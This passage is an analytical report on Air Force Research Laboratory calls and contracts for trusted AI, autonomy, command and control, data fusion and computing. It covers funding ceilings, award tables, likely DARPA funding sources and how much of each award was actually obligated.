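In the ninth area, the directorate asks for an Autonomous Aerial Mission Manager (A2M2), software that lets a team of uncrewed aircraft reassign tasks after losing an aircraft or contact with headquarters. The aircraft would exchange messages directly and decide on board, with no central controller for an enemy to destroy. If four aircraft were each searching a quarter of an area and one was shot down, the other three could compare their fuel and positions and divide the lost aircraft's quarter among themselves.

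Lost messages make this difficult. Two aircraft may both take over a task, or each may leave it to the other. The software has to divide the work acceptably even when the aircraft have different information about which of them are still flying.

The directorate also has a much larger call for uncrewed aircraft, *Multi-Domain Force Applications and Traffic Management for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (M-FAT)*, which has a ceiling of $499 million and closes in August 2030.

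### Human authority and testing

In the first area, people keep control of the AI models. Software ranks the remedies, but an operator chooses one, and a new model goes onto a platform only after approval. The passages DefenseScoop quotes do not specify who approves it or which tests it must pass. This gap matters because testing takes time, and a unit in combat will want to shorten the tests.

Control over a model is also different from control over a weapon. Air RAID would recommend weapons, which implies that a person decides, but public accounts of Air RAID and A2M2 don't specify which actions need human approval. The Pentagon set a separate policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, so there is little need to restate it in a research call. A2M2's designers still have to decide which actions need approval, because when headquarters is out of contact, nobody there can approve a change of task.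 Any rule against taking over an attack therefore has to be in the software before takeoff.

For the first area, the Defense Department plans live experiments at military exercises to check that companies have met their technical milestones. The experiments should be more realistic than laboratory tests, though an exercise lasting a few days may not produce the rare conditions that cause drift.

According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the directorate will judge the eleventh area's planning software on its speed, how well it allocates resources and whether its plans beat those made separately in each field. The magazine mentions no measure of how often the software proposes a dangerous plan or how often operators catch one. Software could work quickly and produce better plans on average, but still occasionally produce a disastrous one.

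### Data fusion and target tracking

Two other calls cover the information that commanders and their AI systems rely on. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Adaptive Fusion, Analysis & Reasoning of multi-source data (AFAR)* (2023) seeks ways to combine and interpret data from many sources. Its ceiling was $25 million when it opened in August 2023. The directorate raised this to $37 million and then, in September 2025, to $99.9 million. The call has four research areas, as the Air Force Research Laboratory describes:

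- automated extraction of intelligence about targets;
- finding and engaging many moving targets;
- combining traditional intelligence with publicly available information;
- "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks of several steps with limited supervision, an area added in March 2025.

Combining sources reduces errors only if the sources are independent. If two independent sensors each wrongly report a missile launcher 10 percent of the time, both will do so only 1 percent of the time. But if two reports rely on the same false social-media post, the second adds no evidence.

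The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Advanced Tracking Architecture Using AI (ATA-AI)* (2024) is a call for work on tracking targets over time with AI and high-performance computers. It has a ceiling of $99 million and closes in July 2029. A tracker has to group detections that belong to the same object, and it can swap two vehicles' identities when they pass each other. In the public summary, the directorate asks for innovative tracking but doesn't mention assurance. It offers only contracts and other transactions under this call, not grants.

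### Earlier calls

The directorate was already asking about trust in autonomous systems in 2012. Under Machine Intelligence for Mission-Focused Autonomy, a program in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Integrated Command & Control* (2012), it asked how software agents could learn from users' feedback and show how they reach decisions, and what should happen if a user disagrees with the results. In 2019 it sought prototypes for practical tasks, such as monitoring medical evacuation flights, in Operationalizing Machine Learning for Command and Control, a $24.9 million call that Inside Defense reported. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Stratagem* (2019), a $9.9 million call, started from AI that plays video games. The directorate wanted agents that could match and then exceed expert players in wargames of up to 100 one-day turns, learn from human players, and transfer their strategies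 to military simulations. The games would use simple probabilities to settle each battle, so an agent might win by exploiting a rule that has no equivalent in war. Fight Tonight continued this approach by putting AI into an interactive game for planning air operations, as Shephard Media's *BAE Systems harnesses artificial intelligence for air operations planning* describes. Its first white papers were due in January 2022, according to Cleat's copy of the notice.

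## Who has received the awards, and how is the money spread across the fields?

The directorate's funding ceilings are weighted heavily toward computing hardware. Its contracts are spread more evenly across the fields. Most of its trusted AI contracts appear to use money from DARPA or small-business programs, not from the directorate's own open calls.

### The ceilings compared

| Call | Ceiling | Share of first three | Share of all four |
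| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme Computing | $497.9 million | 71% | 62% |
| Foundations of Trusted Systems | $99.9 million | 14% | 13% |
| Command and control | $99 million | 14% | 12% |
| Data fusion (AFAR) | $99.9 million | not counted | 13% |
| Total | | $696.8 million | $796.7 million |

These shares don't measure spending on trusted AI, because a ceiling is only the most that can be spent. DefenseScoop nonetheless described the $99 million for command and control as "allotted". GovCon Wire's *AFRL Seeks White Papers for $498M Extreme Computing Broad Agency Announcement* more carefully described the $497.9 million for Extreme Computing as "potential". That ceiling covers nanoscale materials and space computing as well as robust machine learning, and the public summary doesn't break it down by topic.

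The percentages also depend on which calls are counted. Adding the $499 million call for uncrewed aircraft and the $99 million tracking call would cut computing's share from 62 to 36 percent. A call's ceiling can also rise without any new award. At its original ceiling of $25 million, AFRL's *Adaptive Fusion, Analysis & Reasoning of multi-source data (AFAR)* (2023) would have had 3 percent of the four-call total instead of 13.

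### What the contract list shows

AFRL (2025) lists its active contracts as of 22 September 2025, with each contract's holder, completion date and value. The values include every option, so they are award values rather than obligations. The directorate's entries include AI research, snow removal and floor mat rental.

Adding up the whole value column would give a meaningless total. Five companies each have a $950 million entry for Agile Cyber Technology 3, but the companies appear to share a single ceiling. Many orders placed under such umbrella contracts show a value of $0.

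The list also leaves out grants and cooperative agreements, the usual awards for universities. In an award number such as FA8750-24-C-B104, "24" is the fiscal year and "C" means a contract. Grants and cooperative agreements have a digit in place of the "C".

The next table sorts 49 of the directorate's contracts and orders by the main purpose stated in the title or description. It excludes quantum computing, site services, general cyber and intelligence work, and projects identified only by a code name. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the University of Texas at San Antonio's $18.2 million contract for "cyber resilient and assured" missions could have gone under assured software.

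| Field | Awards | Total maximum value | Largest award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification and assured software | 8 | $87.3 million | Tangram Flex, $29.5 million |
| AI hardware | 5 | $54.3 million | IBM, $48.2 million |
| AI for command, planning and autonomy | 6 | $38.4 million | LGS Innovations, $14.3 million |
| Quantum-inspired computing | 4 | $38.4 million | SRI International, $12.5 million |
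| Software containment | 8 | $36.5 million | University of Pennsylvania, $13.6 million |
| Assured and explainable AI | 13 | $32 million | Vanderbilt University, $5.7 million |
| T-Core processor and related chips | 5 | $17.5 million | GE Aviation Systems, $8.5 million |

The three computing fields account for 36 percent of the $304.4 million total, well below computing's 62 percent share of the ceilings. Assured and explainable AI has the most awards but only 11 percent of the value.

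None of these fields is among the directorate's biggest commitments, which include a counter-drone contract worth up to $490.4 million and two intelligence-systems orders of more than $400 million each. The directorate spent $347 million on contracts for all purposes in fiscal 2023, according to Federal Compass's copy of the Air Force Research Laboratory notice for Extreme Computing. To reach the four ceilings in five years, it would have to spend about $159 million a year, or 46 percent of the fiscal 2023 total, which seems unlikely given the size of its other work.

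### Assured AI and where its money comes from

The last column of this table is an inference, because AFRL does not list the source of the money.

| Recipient | Work | Maximum value | Ends | Probable source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vanderbilt University | Assured neuro-symbolic components | $5.7 million | August 2027 | DARPA |
| University of California | Provably correct neuro-symbolic systems | $5.4 million | August 2027 | DARPA |
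| SRI International | Trustworthy neuro-symbolic models of the world | $5.4 million | July 2027 | DARPA |
| Rockwell Collins | Neuro-symbolic perception and reasoning | $3.3 million | June 2027 | DARPA |
| Charles River Analytics | Explainable reinforcement learning | $1.8 million | August 2026 | Small-business program |
| Assured Information Security | Language models that support answers with evidence | $1.8 million | September 2026 | Small-business program |
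| Critical Technologies | Explaining reinforcement learning | $1.8 million | September 2026 | Small-business program |
| Avirtek | Resilient machine learning | $1.8 million | September 2026 | Small-business program |
| Trusted Space | "Shielded" learning for satellite swarms | $1.8 million | August 2026 | Small-business program |
| Vadum | Explainable analysis of command data by language models | $1.8 million | August 2026 | Small-business program |
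| SRC | Robust machine learning for surveillance | $1.3 million | August 2028 | Unknown |
| Metron | Reliable, explainable classification of electronic signals | $0.1 million | February 2026 | Small-business program |
| Research Associates of Syracuse | Reliable, explainable classification of electronic signals | $0.1 million | January 2026 | Small-business program |

Neuro-symbolic systems combine a neural network with explicit rules or logic. A network might recognize a vehicle in an image, while rules determine whether a drone may approach it. Engineers can prove properties of the rules more easily than of the network. However, a correct rule applied to a misidentified vehicle still gives a bad result. The "shield" in shielded learning is a kind of run-time monitor, like those in the trusted-systems call.

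The four neuro-symbolic contracts almost certainly belong to DARPA's Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning program. They match it in subject, all date from fiscal 2023, and end within about two months of each other. The directorate would then be only DARPA's contracting agent. The award numbers begin with FA8750 whether the money is DARPA's or the directorate's, so they don't identify the funder. Adding these contracts to a total for DARPA's program would count them twice.

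The small-business awards are recognizable by their size. Six are worth $1.78 million to $1.8 million, and two are just under $140,000. Elsewhere in the list, AFRL labels contracts of nearly $1.8 million as Phase II of Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), a federal program that pays small companies to develop new technology. SBIR often funds competing companies on one topic, which would account for two companies working on explaining reinforcement learning and two on classifying electronic signals.

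If these inferences are right, DARPA accounts for $19.7 million of the $32 million and small-business programs for $11 million. SRC's $1.3 million contract, Groovy Chameleon, would then be the only one of the 13 without signs of another funding source. The directorate may also support trusted AI through grants, which the list would not show.

Eight of the 13 contracts were due to end by September 2026. Unless AFRL has extended or replaced those eight, only five remain, worth at most $21 million in total.

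Boston Fusion has a related contract, worth up to $725,000 through January 2027, to design physical alterations that would make an enemy's AI less accurate when it observes US forces. The research could also help defenders find weaknesses in American systems, but the contract is not in the table because its stated purpose is deception.

### Verification, hardware and command

| Field | Recipient | Work | Maximum value | Ends |
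| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Tangram Flex | "Assurance" | $29.5 million | September 2026 |
| | Galois | Verification for working software engineers | $21.8 million | November 2027 |
| | Tangram Flex | Verification and validation of designs | $17.2 million | June 2030 |
| | Red Balloon Security | Testing of verification tools | $6.5 million | November 2027 |
| | BAE Systems | Sample systems for trying out verification tools | $6.1 million | November 2027 |
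| | Invincea Labs | High-assurance software development | $3.8 million | November 2027 |
| | Tangram Flex | Continuous assurance testing | $1.2 million | May 2026 |
| | University of California, Riverside | Services built on a verified microkernel | $1.1 million | June 2028 |
| AI hardware | IBM | NorthPole AI processors | $48.2 million | July 2027 |
| | Information Systems Laboratories | Signal processing on neuromorphic chips | $1.8 million | February 2027 |
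| | BrainChip | Neuromorphic radar classification | $1.8 million | February 2026 |
| | SUNY Research Foundation | Nanoscale electronics and resistive memory | $1.7 million | June 2028 |
| | AISensation | AI on very small devices | $0.9 million | September 2027 |
| Command and autonomy | LGS Innovations | Coordination of autonomous agents | $14.3 million | August 2028 |
| | CACI | Planning and sharing of AI models | $9.3 million | July 2028 |
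| | Black River Systems | Next Generation Command and Control | $5 million | November 2028 |
| | BAE Systems | Artificial Intelligence Command and Control | $4.3 million | November 2027 |
| | Charles River Analytics | Game-playing agents for military planning | $3.7 million | July 2028 |
| | Toyon Research | AI for satellite swarms | $1.8 million | February 2027 |

DARPA probably funds much of the verification work as well. Red Balloon's and BAE's entries both mention PROVERS, a DARPA program to make formal verification practical for engineers who aren't specialists. Galois's and Invincea's contracts have similar aims and end within the same two weeks of November 2027, so they are probably part of PROVERS too. The four contracts together are worth up to $38.2 million.

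The Riverside project is much smaller, but it is a good example of formal methods in use. It builds on seL4, a microkernel whose developers proved that its code meets its specification. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. The proof can help keep a faulty program from interfering with others, but it doesn't show that the programs running on seL4 are correct.

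Software containment also limits the damage from flaws by dividing a program into compartments, so that an attacker who takes over one can't easily reach the rest. Charles River, Raytheon BBN, the University of Pennsylvania and SRI have contracts for this work worth up to $35.8 million in total, which all end between 6 and 14 March 2028. The contracts match another DARPA program, Compartmentalization and Privilege Management.

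The quantum-inspired awards fund work on Ising machines, which search for good solutions to scheduling and other optimization problems by letting many linked two-state elements settle into a low-energy pattern. The recipients are SRI, Raytheon BBN, Pennsylvania and the University of Minnesota, and the money probably came from a DARPA program on quantum-inspired computing. All the contracts that appear to be DARPA's total about $132 million, or 43 percent of the $304.4 million.

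IBM's contract makes up 89 percent of the AI hardware total, and the other four hardware contracts come to $6.1 million. IBM's NorthPole processor keeps its memory beside its computing units to save energy. Nothing in the list ties the contract to the Extreme Computing call. If it came from that call, it would use about 10 percent of the ceiling and be 16 times the largest normal award.

Four of the command contracts, those of CACI, Black River, BAE and Charles River, closely match topics in the command-and-control call. Their combined maximum is $22.3 million. According to Defense Daily, the directorate planned $40.9 million of awards under the call for fiscal 2024 and 2025. If all four contracts came from the call, they would account for a little over half of that amount. Grants, other transactions or contracts with vaguer titles could make up the rest, or the directorate may have awarded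 less than it planned.

The link between a call and a contract is clearer in data fusion. In its first year, the AFRL call accepted white papers in only two areas, one of them "Adaptive Knowledge and Information for Target Analysis". CACI has a contract with the same title, worth up to $662,082 and ending in September 2027.

Commercial databases link some other awards to notices, but less reliably. Cleat's copy of AFRL's trusted-systems notice lists Lockheed Martin as an awardee, with $328,000, and its copy of the command-and-control notice lists BAE, with $1,414,495. Neither amount matches a directorate contract in the September 2025 list. They may be later awards or partial payments, or Cleat may have attached them to the wrong notices.

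### How much of an award is committed

Contract announcements usually lead with the maximum value and give the first obligation near the end. The difference can be enormous.

| Recipient | Maximum value | Obligated at signing | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riverside Research | $27,579,082 | $40,000 | 0.1% |
| BAE Systems | $8,909,932 | $100,000 | 1.1% |
| North Point Defense | $15,962,643 | $1,366,500 | 8.6% |
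| Assured Information Security | $98,500,000 | $8,647,421 | 8.8% |

The amounts in the headlines add up to $151 million, but the government had committed only $10.2 million when it signed. Small first payments are normal for multi-year research, so you can't tell from the figures at signing how much a company will eventually receive.

In September 2022, BAE won a contract worth up to $8,909,932 for an AI analytics platform that would demonstrate 3D modeling and create training data. BAE was one of two bidders under an open broad agency announcement, according to AFCEA's *AI for the Air Force*. The work was due to end on 29 September 2025. HigherGov's *FA875022C1524*, a contract record last modified in January 2026, lists the contract as complete with total obligations of $250,000, or 2.8 percent of its maximum value.

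HigherGov attributes gaps of this kind mainly to options that the government didn't exercise. Unused options should make a contract's current value lower than its potential value, but the same record lists both as $8.9 million for BAE's contract. The government more likely funded the contract in installments and stopped after $250,000, though the public record doesn't include a reason. One case also isn't enough to show how often this happens.

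North Point's contract, reported by Defense Daily, is for AI and machine-learning techniques and has almost the same description as BAE's. Its number, FA8750-22-C-1522, is two before BAE's, so the contracts may have come from the same announcement. Riverside's contract is for AI that speeds up intelligence collection and helps analysts notice new patterns of activity. It attracted two offers, according to Defense Daily, and could be worth almost as much as all 13 assured-AI contracts combined.

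### A small-business contract that looks like a research award

Assured Information Security (AIS), a company in Rome, has a $98.5 million contract for AI that improves the cyber capabilities of the Air Force and combatant commands. AIS describes it as an SBIR Phase III award, meaning a contract that continues work from earlier SBIR projects but uses money from outside the SBIR program. It therefore shouldn't be counted in totals for the directorate's open research announcements or for SBIR's budget.

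According to AFCEA's *Air Force Awards Contract To Increase Cyber Capabilities*, only $5,000 of the first $8.6 million came from research and development funds and the rest was operations and maintenance money, so "research" describes the initial funding poorly. The $98.5 million is the most the government can order through July 2028. AFRL's list shows one order under the contract, named Tenshu, with a value of $0, so it doesn't show how much the government has ordered.

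The contract is for using AI as a tool in cyber operations, which is different from showing that an AI system is trustworthy, even though the contractor has "Assured" in its name.

### Awards missing from the 2025 list

The Central New York Business Journal reported that SRC has also won a $24 million contract for machine learning and low-power computers for aircraft, spacecraft and ground systems. The work fits Extreme Computing closely, but the Journal doesn't name the call. The contract isn't in the September 2025 list, so AFRL probably signed it later. It would be by far SRC's largest award among those discussed here, but it is for embedded AI in general, with no stated focus on robustness.

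GovContractFinder's *Scalable Monitoring And Re-Tasking (SMART)* (2026) lists a $3,299,914 contract that the directorate awarded on 30 June 2026. The entry doesn't name the recipient or describe the project. "Re-tasking" suggests autonomous vehicles or sensors, but a title is weak evidence. The contract's number ends in B052, and the directorate numbers its contracts roughly in order, so it had probably signed dozens of others in fiscal 2026 by that date.

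### What the public record cannot show

Many contracts have code names that don't reveal their purpose. Raytheon BBN has a $69.1 million contract named Wild Card, worth more than twice the total for the assured-AI group, and Anduril has a $20.3 million contract named Yellowstone. Either may or may not involve AI. Expedition Technology has a $5 million contract named Firetail and a $3 million contract named ARES, the latter for "novel techniques" in AI and machine learning. That description is too vague to show whether the work includes assurance.

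Other titles don't mention AI, though it may be important to the work. Raytheon BBN also has a contract worth up to $33.7 million for software to plan air operations, in a project that includes gaming. The description doesn't mention AI, so the contract is not in the command total.

University awards are especially hard to count. Virginia Tech has a $5 million contract for algorithms to track and assess objects in space and a $1.5 million contract for network security, neither described as trusted AI. Georgia Tech has no directorate contract in the list. Both could still have grants or subcontracts on a company's award. USAspending, the federal spending database, lists grants, and researchers usually acknowledge award numbers beginning with FA8750 in their papers. They often name DARPA too when it supplied the money, so the acknowledgments are more useful than the contract list for tracing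 the source of a project's funding.
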